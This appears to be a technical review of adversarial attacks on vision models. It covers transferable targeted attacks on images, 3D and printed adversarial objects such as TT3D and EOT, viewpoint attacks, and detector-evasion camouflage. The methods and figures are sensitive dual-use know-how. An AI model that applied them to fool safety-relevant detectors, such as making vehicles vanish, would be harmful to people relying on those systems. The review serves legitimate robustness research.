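As these remedies make the attacks transfer better, they also make the patterns look more like the target class. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change, people could see features of the target in the results. *Dual-Flow* (2025) describes CGNC's patterns as small, repeated pieces of the target class and its own patterns as more complete pictures of that class. A classifier given the *Dual-Flow* pattern without the photograph returns the target label with fairly high probability. According to *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), adding more features of a sea lion to a picture steadily raises the probability of "sea lion".

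If someone pastes a sea lion into a photograph of a street, a classifier that returns "sea lion" has made no real mistake. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to highly transferable attacks in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*. They argue that such methods typically add strong visual features of the target class, and so violate the requirement to preserve what the picture shows. Adding these features is an easy way to make a label transfer, because classifiers that disagree about odd pictures still agree about pictures with clear evidence of a class.

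Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues built an attack that generates new pictures of a particular object, such as one person's dog, in other poses and places while trying to preserve its identity. It produced the target label in up to 97.8% of cases on ResNet-50, the surrogate, but so rarely on other networks that they counted a transfer whenever the target was among the victim's top 100 labels. Even then, the rates on five ordinarily trained networks were 20% to 41%, compared with 10% for a random ranking of 1,000 labels. This suggests that transfer suffers when an attacker avoids drawing the target. But they also chose, from ten candidates for each picture, one that only just fooled the surrogate. With a single candidate per picture, the rates were 23% to 53%, so part of the weakness came from the selection.

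Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, took the opposite approach and deliberately put a second object, which they call a carrier, in the background. They used 20 subjects and 30 target classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and no limit on the size of the change. They counted a transfer when the target was among the victim network's top five labels. The average transfer rate on unseen networks was 2.2% without a carrier and 3% to 7% with an unrelated or only loosely similar object as the carrier. It rose to between 34% and 55% when the carrier was a real example of the target class, depending on how they built the picture.

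They give two replies to the objection that the carrier alone explains the attack's success. One is that people still see the original subject. Three raters chose the main subject of each of 5,400 attacked pictures from four labels, and the majority chose the original subject in 5,398 cases. This doesn't answer the objection, because a picture of a dog with a small zebra behind it has a dog as its main subject, but "zebra" is still a correct label for part of the picture.

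The other reply is that the attack also succeeds on the surrogate when the unattacked picture, carrier included, doesn't have the target among its top five labels. The most transferable version put the target in ResNet-50's top five for 544 of 600 pictures (90.67%), and for 82.50% of the pictures that didn't have it there beforehand. These figures imply that at least 280 of the 600 pictures (47%) had the target in the top five before any attack. The same calculation gives about 46% for the second most transferable version. The two versions transferred to unseen networks at rates of 55% and 52%. If those networks recognise the carriers about as well as ResNet-50 does, the visible object accounts for most of the transfer.

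Jiang and colleagues also covered the carrier with white in 1,130 pictures that had produced the target label. The label disappeared in 52.8% of them. In the rest, the attack must have left enough evidence for the target elsewhere in the picture, which is closer to an adversarial effect. The test measures what supports the label in the attacked pictures, but it doesn't separate the carrier's ordinary appearance from the attack's changes to it.

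The objection is weaker when the attacker can change each pixel value by only 16 levels out of 255. Adding a faint pattern with some features of a sea lion to a street scene doesn't make it a picture of a sea lion. Zhao and colleagues similarly expect that small changes, even meaningful ones, won't alter what people see, though this is an expectation and not the result of a test with people. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) notes that the patterns in targeted attacks generally agree with human perception, so a viewer may notice something of the target class while still naming the original object correctly.

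Lowering the limit on pixel changes shows which methods depend on drawing the target. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, halving the limit from 16 to 8 levels cut the generator's success on DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 37.5% with one surrogate and from 92.9% to 63.2% with four. They had predicted this because the generator relies heavily on clear patterns of the target class. The logit attack also lost much of its success with one surrogate, but with four it fell only from 99.4% to 92.6%. A chosen label can therefore transfer very well without a large visible change, at least when the surrogates together capture what the victim model responds to.

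## What does a 3D object add to the difficulty?

Transferable targeted attacks on images give the victim model one finished picture. An attacker with a 3D object controls only the object, and each picture of it also depends on the camera's position, the lighting and the background. The same surface has to produce the target label in every picture.

### One surface for every view

Suppose a victim model classifies 100 pictures of an altered cup, taken from all sides. It labels 40 correctly and misclassifies the other 60: 25 as "bucket", 20 as "lampshade" and 15 as "plate". The untargeted success rate is 60%. The targeted success rate is 25% if the attacker chose "bucket" in advance, lower for the other two labels, and zero for "rifle". The targeted rate can't exceed the share of pictures given the most common wrong label.

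Let z_k(v) be the logit of label k in view v, with y as the true label and t as the target. To succeed from every view, an attack needs:

Untargeted: for each v, z_k(v) > z_y(v) for at least one wrong label k

Targeted: for each v, z_t(v) > z_k(v) for every other label k

An untargeted attack can push each view of the cup towards whichever wrong label k is closest, perhaps "plate" from above and "bucket" from the side. A targeted attack has to reach the same label t in every view, including those where t is unusually far away. The front and back of the cup never appear in the same picture, so each needs its own evidence for t, and that evidence has to work at many sizes and angles.

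In *VIPA*, optimising for more views helped both untargeted and targeted attacks, but the targeted attack still succeeded much less often. The experiment optimised projected light patterns for one, five or nine views of three new scenes, then tested them in photographs taken from 20 other positions per scene. With one view, the untargeted pattern fooled the three known classifiers in 50.7% of cases, and the targeted pattern produced the chosen label in 10.2%. With nine views, the rates were 79.3% and 29.4%. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 3.7 for both attacks.

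### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging over viewpoints that 3D attacks rely on. For their simulated objects, they averaged over every rotation, small changes in distance and position, different lighting, and plain backgrounds of different colours.

At each step, the method samples 40 poses and renders the object in each. It calculates how every colour in the texture affects the visible change and the target's probability p_t. It then averages these effects over the 40 images and adjusts the texture slightly. Rendering is slow, so Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of the poses from one step to the next. The averaging does little to reinforce a pattern that works from only a few angles. Because the loss is −log p_t, the views where the target's probability is lowest also have the most influence.

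"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports tests on 10 objects with 20 random target classes each, which gave 200 textures, each viewed in 100 new poses. For comparison, the paper also applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to 1,000 flat photographs, which are rotated by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaled and shifted. The table also includes the two 3D-printed objects.

| Test | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
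|---|---|---|---|
| Flat photographs, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 3D objects, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

In simulation, untargeted attacks succeed about 99% of the time on both photographs and objects, but the targeted success rate is 13 percentage points lower for objects. It is lower even though the changes to the objects are about 100 times as large by the paper's measure of colour difference. Results also vary more between objects than between photographs, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points compared with 4.4.

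Many of the misses were close to the target. When the turtle's label wasn't "rifle", it was most often "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The baseball, whose target was "espresso", was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The textures evidently contained features of the target class, but not always enough to produce the exact label.

EOT offers no guarantee outside the chosen range of conditions, and a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object. It also averages over views of the object rather than over models. Athalye and colleagues tested every object on Inception-v3, the network they had used to make it.

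### Ordinary objects in unusual poses

Classifiers also mislabel unaltered objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 detailed models of vehicles and street objects. Inception-v3 labelled 83% of them correctly from common viewpoints, but for the median object it was right in only 3.09% of random poses, which covered all rotations and a wide range of distances. Rotating an object 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled pose was typically enough to cause an error. Alcorn and colleagues consider naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task, but people can easily recognise the objects in many of the mislabelled pictures.

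The wrong labels varied widely. Across the 30 objects, Inception-v3 returned 990 of its 1,000 labels. The median object received 240 different wrong labels, even when only errors made with more than 70% confidence are counted.

Alcorn and colleagues then tested two other networks on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so its 99.9% error rate is weak evidence of transfer. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

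An attacker can also search for viewpoints that cause errors. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan et al., 2022) did this for 100 computer models of objects without changing the objects. ResNet-50 misclassified about 54% of random views within the permitted range, and 98% of the objects when they were shown from the worst viewpoint the search found. The viewpoints found for ResNet-50 also caused errors in nine other classifiers 60% to 90% of the time.

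Dong and colleagues repeated the test with eight real objects, filming each from around its worst viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified seven of them in 81% to 100% of the video frames and never misclassified the eighth, an orange. Four photographs of a school bus all produced the label "harmonica", but four of a warplane, taken from nearly the same position, produced "chime", "go-kart" and, twice, "mower". All eight photographs are untargeted successes, but a targeted attack aiming for any other label would have failed on every one.

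### Do current models still make these errors?

Some vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, handle unusual poses much better than older classifiers. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave models and people pictures of rotated objects with two possible labels each, so guessing would score 50%. Five image classifiers averaged 67.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%. The test was somewhat biased against machines, because nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones another network had misclassified.

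*AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) found larger drops in accuracy on photographs in which software had moved or rotated the main object. GPT-4o answered 75.4% of questions about the original photographs correctly, 56.3% after random changes, and 50.3% after changes optimised on a separate image encoder. Random changes caused most of the drop. Some of the drop may come from flaws in the generated pictures, although the method tries to keep them natural.

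Newer models still have difficulty with viewpoint, although the tests that show this don't measure how often the models misname an object. In *Seeing Across Views* (2025), GPT-5 had the largest drop in accuracy, 18.73%, when the researchers turned most camera views of robot scenes upside down. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that 12 vision-language models detected an object's rotation 87.8% of the time on average, but systematically failed to estimate its angle. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that the image encoders SigLIP2 and TIPS became much worse at picking out objects from extreme viewpoints, while DINOv3 generally did best.

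### Why natural errors favour the untargeted attacker

A victim model misclassifies some views of a 3D object before any attack, about 31% of them for Athalye and colleagues' unaltered objects. These errors already count as successes for an untargeted attacker, but they give a targeted attacker almost nothing, because the attack still has to raise the target above every other label, including the wrong one now in the lead. An untargeted attacker also needs no surrogate for these successes, because the victim makes the errors on its own.

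Natural errors may help a targeted attack slightly. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiments, Inception-v3's median confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, so the target class may overtake a wrong top label more easily.

An attacker who can choose the object's pose has an easier task than one whose object sits on a street and must work in whatever poses the camera sees. Alcorn and colleagues searched for single poses that would produce a chosen label, and for the median combination of object and target they succeeded in 92% of attempts. But they chose the targets from the 50 wrong labels that each object already produced most often, and they tested only the network used in the search.

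Better training could reduce the untargeted attacker's advantage. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that training on difficult viewpoints significantly improves classifiers' robustness to them. But the gains may not extend to new objects. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on misclassified poses, its error rate fell to 6.7% on the objects used in training but was still 89.2% on other objects from the same classes.

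### Changing colour or shape

Xiao and colleagues compared changes to colour and shape on single-coloured models of seven kinds of object, including aeroplanes, bicycles and sofas. They tried to get each object labelled as each of the other six classes, with the camera and lighting fixed. Both methods produced the target label in at least 98.6% of cases, even for the hardest target. Changing the shape therefore works about as well as changing the colour when there is a single known view.

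The two methods affect the picture differently. Apart from the object's outline, the renderer computes the colour of each triangle as

surface colour × [ambient light + sum over lamps of lamp colour × max(l · n, 0)]

where n is the direction the triangle faces and l is the direction of the lamp. A colour attack sets the surface colour directly, with separate values for red, green and blue. A shape attack tilts the triangles, which changes n and makes them brighter or darker. This has no effect where a triangle faces away from every lamp, and under purely ambient light only the outline would change. A shape attack therefore depends heavily on the lighting.

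People hardly noticed the shape changes. Xiao and colleagues showed participants each picture for two seconds and asked them to choose between the true class and the target class. Participants chose the true class in 99.29% of trials.

The shape attack was much less reliable from new angles. The table gives its targeted success rate in 20 unseen views, by how many views the attack used and how far the camera could move around the object.

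| Views used | 15-degree range | 35-degree range | 60-degree range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Even with 15 views, the classifier assigned the target label to fewer than half of the pictures across a 60-degree range. Athalye and colleagues' colour attack averaged 83.4% success over all rotations, but it used different objects and sampled new poses at every step, so the two results don't prove that changing colour works better.

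Xiao and colleagues tested only rendered pictures. Huang and colleagues later printed objects with changes to both colour and shape, so their prints don't show the effect of changing shape alone. They found it difficult to make a targeted attack transfer to other models by changing only the shape, but adding shape changes to a colour attack helped.

### Thousands of free colours

Huang and colleagues blame poor transfer partly on earlier attacks adjusting each vertex's colour separately. The 30 meshes that Alcorn and colleagues used averaged 9,908 triangles. A closed mesh has about half as many vertices as triangles, so a mesh of this size has roughly 5,000 vertices and 15,000 colour values.

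With so many values to adjust, a huge number of different colourings can make the surrogate return "rifle", and the loss doesn't favour those that also work on other models. Averaging over viewpoints removes patterns that work from only one angle, but not those that exploit the surrogate's quirks from every angle, because the same model classifies every view.

The number of colour values can't be the whole explanation. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, about ten times as many, yet the best image attacks often transfer a chosen label. They do this with several surrogates, varied inputs and better losses, and a mesh attack probably needs similar techniques.

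*ViewFool* is at the opposite extreme, with only six numbers to adjust, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. This leaves little room to exploit one model's quirks, which may be part of why its errors transfer so well, but also little room to push a model toward a chosen label. To force an arbitrary label from many views, an attacker needs more adjustable parameters, which also let the attack overfit to the surrogate.

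### From a rendering to a real object

A physical object also has to fool the classifier despite differences between the attacker's renderings and the camera's pictures. If such a difference changes the prediction from "rifle" to "revolver", an attack targeting "rifle" fails, but an untargeted attack still succeeds because both labels are wrong.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of the renderer separately. Their differentiable renderer ignores shadows and light that bounces between surfaces. They took shapes that had almost always produced the target label and rendered them again with Mitsuba, a more realistic program, keeping the same camera, lighting settings and classifiers they had used in the attack. Untargeted success fell to about 60% on both classifiers, but the target label hardly ever appeared. In one further test, they estimated the scene's camera and lighting and varied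 both slightly during the attack, and an altered aeroplane did produce its target label, "hammerhead", in Mitsuba.

Dong and colleagues measured a smaller drop in success for untargeted attacks. They searched for viewpoints using pictures from a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's appearance from photographs, then tested those viewpoints on pictures of the original computer models. Success fell from 98% to 91% on ResNet-50 and from 92% to 88% on ViT. When the search didn't encourage a wide spread of viewpoints, success fell more, from 96% to 87% on ResNet-50 and from 91% to 77% on ViT.

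Printing adds colour errors, which were significant even with advanced commercial printers and varied from one print to the next. Athalye and colleagues included random colour shifts, brightness changes and camera noise in the average that EOT optimises. The turtle's 82% is close to the simulated average of 83.4%, while the baseball's 59% is far below it. These differences don't measure the loss from printing, because the simulated average covers other objects and a narrower range of conditions. A direct measurement would compare renderings and photographs of the same textures.

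The effect of the background is also uncertain. Alcorn and colleagues used a plain background, and Athalye and colleagues optimised textures against solid colours. Dong and colleagues put white paper under their eight real objects, then tested four more without it and found misleading viewpoints for all four. But those attacks were untargeted, so a label for something in the background also counted as a success.

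## How was a chosen label made to transfer from a 3D object?

Until 2023, attackers could make a 3D object produce a chosen label, or make its errors transfer to other models, but no published attack on object classifiers had done both. Huang and colleagues listed seven earlier 3D attacks. The printed turtle and MeshAdv could force a chosen label, but nobody had shown that the label transferred. Four of the others transferred but were untargeted. Huang and colleagues presented their own attack, TT3D, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024 as the first transferable targeted attack on 3D objects.

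Like earlier attacks, TT3D changes an object's colours and shape, but it changes the colours indirectly, through a neural radiance field. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, ten other classifiers returned the target label in 52% to 89% of rendered views. When Huang and colleagues changed the colours directly, the same classifiers returned the target label in 0.8% to 8.7% of views.

### Where the colours come from

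A neural radiance field describes an object as a function that a network learns from pictures:

F(x, d) = (c, σ)

Here x is a point in space, d is the direction of view, c is the colour at that point and σ is its density, or how solid it is. To draw a pixel, a program follows the line of sight and adds up the colours along it, giving most weight to dense points with nothing in front of them. Training adjusts the network until these drawings match the pictures.

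The original design sends every point through one network, which is slow. A grid-based radiance field stores most of the information in a table instead. It divides space into cells and keeps a short list of numbers, called features, at each corner. The features at x are a blend of those at the surrounding corners, and a small network turns them into a colour:

c(x) = M(G(x; Θ_G); Θ_M)

G looks up the stored features Θ_G, and M is the small network with weights Θ_M. A second grid and network do the same for density. The design that TT3D builds on uses grids at several resolutions, so a coarse cell affects a large part of the object and a fine cell affects only a detail.

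TT3D first fits such a field to a few pictures of the object from different sides. A standard algorithm called marching cubes then traces the surface as a mesh, and each vertex takes the colour c(x) at its position. TT3D changes these colours indirectly by adjusting Θ_G and Θ_M, whereas an ordinary mesh attack would adjust them one by one.

### Why shared parameters restrain overfitting

Huang and colleagues attribute overfitting to separate vertex colours and say the radiance field reduces it. The reason is probably not that the field has fewer numbers to adjust. *AdvIRL* (Nguyen, Ergezer and Green, 2024) reports that Instant-NGP, whose grid design TT3D uses, has 13 million parameters, hundreds of times the number of colour values on a typical mesh.

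A better explanation is that the radiance field ties the colours together. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to all the vertex colours. An attack that adjusts the colours directly, with step size η, changes them by −ηg. Now let J be the matrix that records how much each colour changes when each parameter changes. A gradient step on the parameters changes the colours by approximately

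−η J Jᵀ g

Multiplying by Jᵀ adds up the gradients of all the vertices that depend on a parameter, and multiplying by J spreads the resulting change back over those vertices.

Suppose that the colours of 100 vertices depend equally on one parameter. If the gradient pushes every colour one unit brighter, the contributions add up to 100. If it pushes some brighter and others darker at random, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 10, and the parameter can only move all 100 colours together. Broad patterns therefore grow quickly, while isolated specks hardly grow at all. Fine grid cells can still produce small details, but coarse patterns develop sooner. The small network links the colours of even distant vertices because it processes the features of every point on the object.

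This fits how the results look. Huang and colleagues describe the directly adjusted colours as meaningless noise and TT3D's textures as semantically meaningful. Different models are more likely to respond the same way to a recognisable pattern than to a particular arrangement of specks.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that TT3D works because it alters both basic features and more advanced "decision-making" layers. But those layers are in the network that sets the colours, not in any classifier, so altering them doesn't in itself explain why other classifiers return the target label.

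### The objective and its four penalties

TT3D searches for the features Θ_G, the weights Θ_M and the vertex positions that minimise the 3D objective given earlier, with cross-entropy as the loss. The average over viewpoints also covers changes in pose, distance, contrast and blur. The penalty D, whose overall weight is β, has four parts:

D = λ_1 D_rgb + λ_2 D_cd + λ_3 D_lap + λ_4 D_edge

- D_rgb is the average squared difference between pictures of the altered and original objects from the same viewpoints.
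- D_cd, the Chamfer distance, measures how far the vertices of each mesh lie from the nearest vertices of the other.
- D_lap, a smoothing term, grows when a vertex lies far from the average position of its neighbours. Its purpose is to stop the surface from passing through itself.
- D_edge penalises long edges between vertices, to keep the surface smooth.

Only the first part restrains the colours, and none of the four parts sets a hard limit, so a large change is allowed if it lowers the loss enough.

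The attack moves the vertices directly instead of altering the radiance field's density parameters. Huang and colleagues found that altering those parameters would deform the object badly, and that limiting the deformation would require running marching cubes repeatedly during the search.

### The main test

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 100 objects from 30 ImageNet categories. According to their supplement, they also drew the target labels at random from ImageNet's list, so the results reflect an average target class, not an easy one. They don't report results for the hardest targets.

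They used ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates and tested the objects on eleven classifiers (nine convolutional networks and two transformers). Both surrogates are among the eleven, so an object made with one of them faces ten unseen models. Each success rate is calculated from 10,000 pictures, with 100 random views of each of 100 objects.

The baseline was an extended version of MeshAdv that adjusted vertex colours and positions directly. The table compares this baseline with TT3D and two partial versions of it, using results averaged over the ten unseen models.

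| What the attack adjusts | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | Ten unseen models | DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | Ten unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex colours directly | 99.9% | 3.3% | 99.1% | 2.2% |
| Small network only | 56.9% | 33.0% | 58.0% | 19.4% |
| Feature grid only | 80.9% | 52.9% | 89.6% | 31.9% |
| Grid and network (TT3D) | 89.0% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 51.1% |

The baseline does best on its own surrogate and worst on every other model, which is consistent with overfitting. The baseline also succeeds from almost every random view of the object, so averaging over viewpoints can't explain why TT3D transfers.

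The partial versions suggest that having fewer adjustable parameters does not improve transfer. The small network has far fewer parameters than the grid, yet adjusting only the network transfers less well than adjusting only the grid, even relative to success on the surrogate. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the average success rate on unseen models is 58% of the surrogate's rate for the network alone, 65% for the grid alone and 73% for both. An attack apparently needs both enough freedom to build the target pattern and something to keep that pattern coherent.

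With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, TT3D's success rate on unseen models ranged from 51.5% on VGG-19 to 89.1% on DenseNet-121. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, it ranged from 36.5% on the transformer ViT to 71.0% on ResNet-50. The 89.1% is odd because it slightly exceeds the rate on ResNet-101 itself. Huang and colleagues don't explain it, but even without that result, the average over the other nine unseen models is 62.8%.

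Much of the benefit of changing the shape comes from transfer between the same two models. Changing shape as well as colour raised average transfer from 61.1% to 65.4% for objects crafted on ResNet-101 and from 44.7% to 51.1% for those crafted on DenseNet-121. For the ResNet-101 objects, success rose by 16 percentage points on DenseNet-121 and by an average of 3 points on the other nine models, but fell from 91.6% to 89.0% on ResNet-101 itself.

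Huang and colleagues don't report untargeted success. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted rate for objects crafted on ResNet-101 must average between 65% and 100%. An untargeted attack could therefore exceed the targeted success rate by at most 35 points.

### Was the baseline a fair opponent?

Huang and colleagues put no limit on the baseline's colour changes, to emphasise its weaknesses. In image attacks, a larger permitted change usually helps a label to transfer, so the lack of a limit should have favoured the baseline. It also did nothing to discourage noise in the optimiser's output.

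More seriously, the baseline lacked the techniques that had already made image attacks transfer, such as using several surrogates at once or replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss. The test therefore shows that the radiance field greatly improves a plain mesh attack, but not that a mesh attack needs one. A penalty on colour differences between neighbouring vertices would be a simpler way to favour broad patterns, and comparing it with TT3D would show whether smoothness alone is enough.

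TT3D's results are also surprisingly high next to those for flat images, but its changes are less restricted. The logit attack by Zhao and colleagues, crafted on ResNet-50 and allowed to change each pixel value by at most 16 levels, produced the target label on Inception-v3 in 9.4% of cases. TT3D, crafted on ResNet-101 with ordinary cross-entropy, did so in 55.1%, but it has no such cap and can redesign the whole surface.

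### How visible are the changes?

Huang and colleagues compared pictures of the altered and original objects using standard measures of image quality, including peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical pictures. The table also includes PSNR converted into a typical change in brightness levels out of 255. This conversion is approximate because the published figures are averages. All of the altered objects were crafted on ResNet-101 or come from the baseline.

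| Object | SSIM | PSNR | Typical change in levels | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed, not attacked | 0.98 | 39.0 | 3 | – |
| TT3D, β = 10,000 | 0.95 | 33.3 | 6 | above 30% on every model |
| TT3D, β = 1,000 | 0.90 | 28.0 | 10 | 52% to 89% on unseen models |
| TT3D, β = 100 | 0.87 | 22.5 | 19 | above 80% on most models |
| Colours adjusted directly | 0.83 | 13.8 | 52 | 1% to 9% on unseen models |

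The main results use β = 1,000. The baseline changed the pictures about five times as much as TT3D did and still hardly transferred, so the size of the change doesn't explain TT3D's advantage. But within TT3D, larger changes clearly transfer better.

The typical change of 10 levels probably understates how much the object changed, because Huang and colleagues optimised the objects against a white background, which the attack can't alter. If the object filled half of the picture, the typical change on its surface would be about 14 levels, and some patches would change much more.

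The evaluation didn't include human viewers, so it isn't known how often people would notice the changes or misname the object. The objection that an attack may partly be drawing its target class also applies to TT3D, because its textures are meaningful patterns rather than noise. A loaf of bread that classifiers label "stove" is a more convincing adversarial object if people see no trace of a stove on it.

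### Other renderers and printed objects

The main results come from images rendered with Nvdiffrast, the differentiable renderer used in the attack. Huang and colleagues also rendered the objects in MeshLab and Blender, which the attack never used, and 3D-printed 20 objects, ten for each surrogate. They placed each printed object on three backgrounds and circled it with a smartphone for about 20 seconds, which gave 200 video frames each time.

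Their main paper reports that 76% to 92% of the frames received the target label. Those figures are for the surrogates, so they don't measure transfer. The supplement gives the results for unseen models, and the last row of the table averages them over the three backgrounds.

| Pictures | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | Ten unseen models | DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | Ten unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
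| Nvdiffrast | 89.0% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 51.1% |
| MeshLab | 60.7% | 48.7% | 74.7% | 39.2% |
| Blender | 83.9% | 47.9% | 88.8% | 35.3% |
| Video of printed objects | 83.1% | 51.6% | 82.4% | 38.1% |

In Huang and colleagues' own results, changing the renderer lowers the attack's average transfer to unseen models by 12 to 18 percentage points. The largest single drop is 38 points, from 89.1% to 51.2%, when DenseNet-121 classifies MeshLab pictures of objects crafted on ResNet-101. This contradicts their conclusion that there is "no significant performance degradation across different rendering environments". Still, the attack keeps roughly 70% or more of its average transfer, whereas MeshAdv's target labels almost disappeared in a new renderer.

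On unseen models, the printed objects did about as well as the objects in MeshLab and Blender. Success rates ranged from 21% to 90% for objects crafted on ResNet-101 and from 21% to 77% for those crafted on DenseNet-121, depending on the model and the background. For the same ten objects, ResNet-50 returned the target label in 42% of frames on one background and 85% on another.

Ten objects per surrogate is a small sample, even with many frames per video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If one object always succeeded instead of always failing, the average success rate would rise by ten percentage points. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the objects to print. Filming in a circle also covers a narrower range of views than random rendering, which may be why ResNet-101 returned the target label more often for the printed objects than for the MeshLab pictures.

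### A detector and a caption writer

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the target label transfers to models that do more than choose from ImageNet's list. They showed the objects, on a white background, to a zero-shot detector, which looks for whatever a user names in words. The detector found the target label with a score above 0.5, which they counted as a success, in 76.94% of cases.

This is higher than the average for unseen classifiers, but the test may also be easier, because a detector can report a target without ranking it first. A detector asked to find a stove in a picture containing only an unaltered loaf of bread might sometimes mark the bread, and Huang and colleagues give no figure for how often this happens with unaltered objects.

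They also used BLIP, a captioning model, to describe pictures of 100 objects, each from three random viewpoints. Of the 300 captions, 97 (32.33%) included the target label. Although this rate is much lower, it may be better evidence of transfer, because BLIP can use any words and is unlikely to mention a randomly chosen label by accident. But a caption that mentions both the original object and the target would also count, so the test doesn't show that the target replaced the true label.

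### Was TT3D really the first?

The claim holds for classifying ordinary objects, but an earlier attack on face recognition had combined a 3D surface, a chosen outcome and transfer. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes printed meshes that attackers wear on their faces to impersonate a particular person. Three of its authors also worked on TT3D, which doesn't cite it.

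The two papers make nearly the same argument about overfitting. Yang and colleagues also avoid adjusting the vertices directly, but they use a statistical face model that describes shape, expression and texture with 224 numbers. This search space is small, unlike a radiance field's, and contains only plausible faces. They report deceiving three commercial recognition services, two mobile phones and two access control systems.

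Impersonation differs somewhat from forcing an ImageNet label. The system accepts two faces as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to make one label outscore hundreds of others. Yang and colleagues also start the search from a reconstruction of the chosen person's face. Some of the success may therefore come simply from the mask resembling that person.

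### What came after TT3D

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of TT3D. Researchers have used parts of its approach in later attacks, but mostly to study different questions.

*AdvIRL* is the closest in method. It alters the parameters of a radiance field, but it queries the victim model, a version of CLIP, instead of using a surrogate. The attack used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries changes and keeps those that earn a higher reward. CLIP labeled a truck "cannon" in 15 of 20 pictures and a horse "triceratops", its target label, in 8 of 20. An untargeted attack on the same horse caused errors in all 20. A targeted attack took two days on average, and Nguyen and colleagues blame slow progress on the 13 million adjustable parameters. They didn't test whether the altered objects also fool other models.

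Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about vertex colours in *Tex3D*, an attack on models that control robots. They cite TT3D for the danger of overfitting, but their remedy is to adjust vertex colours rather than every pixel of the flat image wrapped round the object. That image has far more values to adjust than the mesh has vertices. Colours between vertices are blends of the vertex colours, so adjusting vertex colours also favours smooth patterns.

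The two papers are therefore compatible. Each step from texture pixels to vertex colours to a radiance field makes larger areas of the surface change together. In *Tex3D*, using vertex colours raised the average rate of untargeted task failure by 4 to 11 percentage points on the attacked models. Chen and colleagues say that vertex colours also improve transfer, but their cross-model results cover only the full method and count any failed task, not the chosen action.

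*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) favours broad patterns by optimising the texture for distant views first, where only coarse patterns are visible, and adding fine detail for closer views later. *UV-Attack* (2025) extends radiance-field attacks from rigid objects, such as those in TT3D, to moving people. It attacks person detectors, where the usual goal is to make the detector miss someone, not give them a chosen label.

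Transfer between models remains difficult even without a chosen label. In 2026, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* named it one of two main bottlenecks for adversarial patterns on 3D objects, along with robustness in the physical world.

Defences have had mixed results against textured objects. Chen and colleagues tried compressing the camera image, blurring it, adding noise and reducing the number of colours. The robot's failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%, compared with 88.1% without a defence. A broad pattern that still works when the viewpoint and lighting change is unlikely to stop working because software slightly degrades the image.

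*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the viewer moves to collect more views before deciding what the object is. This should work best against an attack that succeeds from only a few angles. The paper's tests include textures optimised over the whole range of positions the viewer can reach, but those textures are designed to cause any wrong label rather than a chosen one. With TT3D, the extra views could even make the viewer more confident in the error, because they would often produce the same wrong label.

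## What does a chosen outcome mean for detectors, vision-language models and robots?

Many vision systems don't return one label from a fixed list, so researchers have to decide what counts as a chosen outcome. In general, an attack succeeds if the victim's output g(x') falls within a set A of acceptable outputs. Both the size of A and the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks depend on how success is defined.

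| Victim model | Output | Any error | Chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | boxes with labels and scores | a missed or mislabelled object | one particular false label |
| Vision-language model | text | a wrong description | a description of what the attacker chose |
| Robot-control model | a movement at each step | a failed task | a prescribed movement |

### Making a car disappear

A detector gives each candidate box a label and a confidence score, and reports only the boxes whose score passes a threshold. An attacker can therefore make it miss a car by pushing the "car" score below the threshold, without raising the score of any wrong label.

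Most camouflage for vehicles aims at this result. *SABER* (2025) says such work aims to conceal objects from detectors, although its own attack places an object in the scene to disrupt the detection of other vehicles. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical loss. In each picture, the attack takes the predicted box that best overlaps the car's true position and minimises the detector's confidence that the box contains a car. Like the untargeted loss for a classifier, this loss has no target class and only lowers the true label's score.

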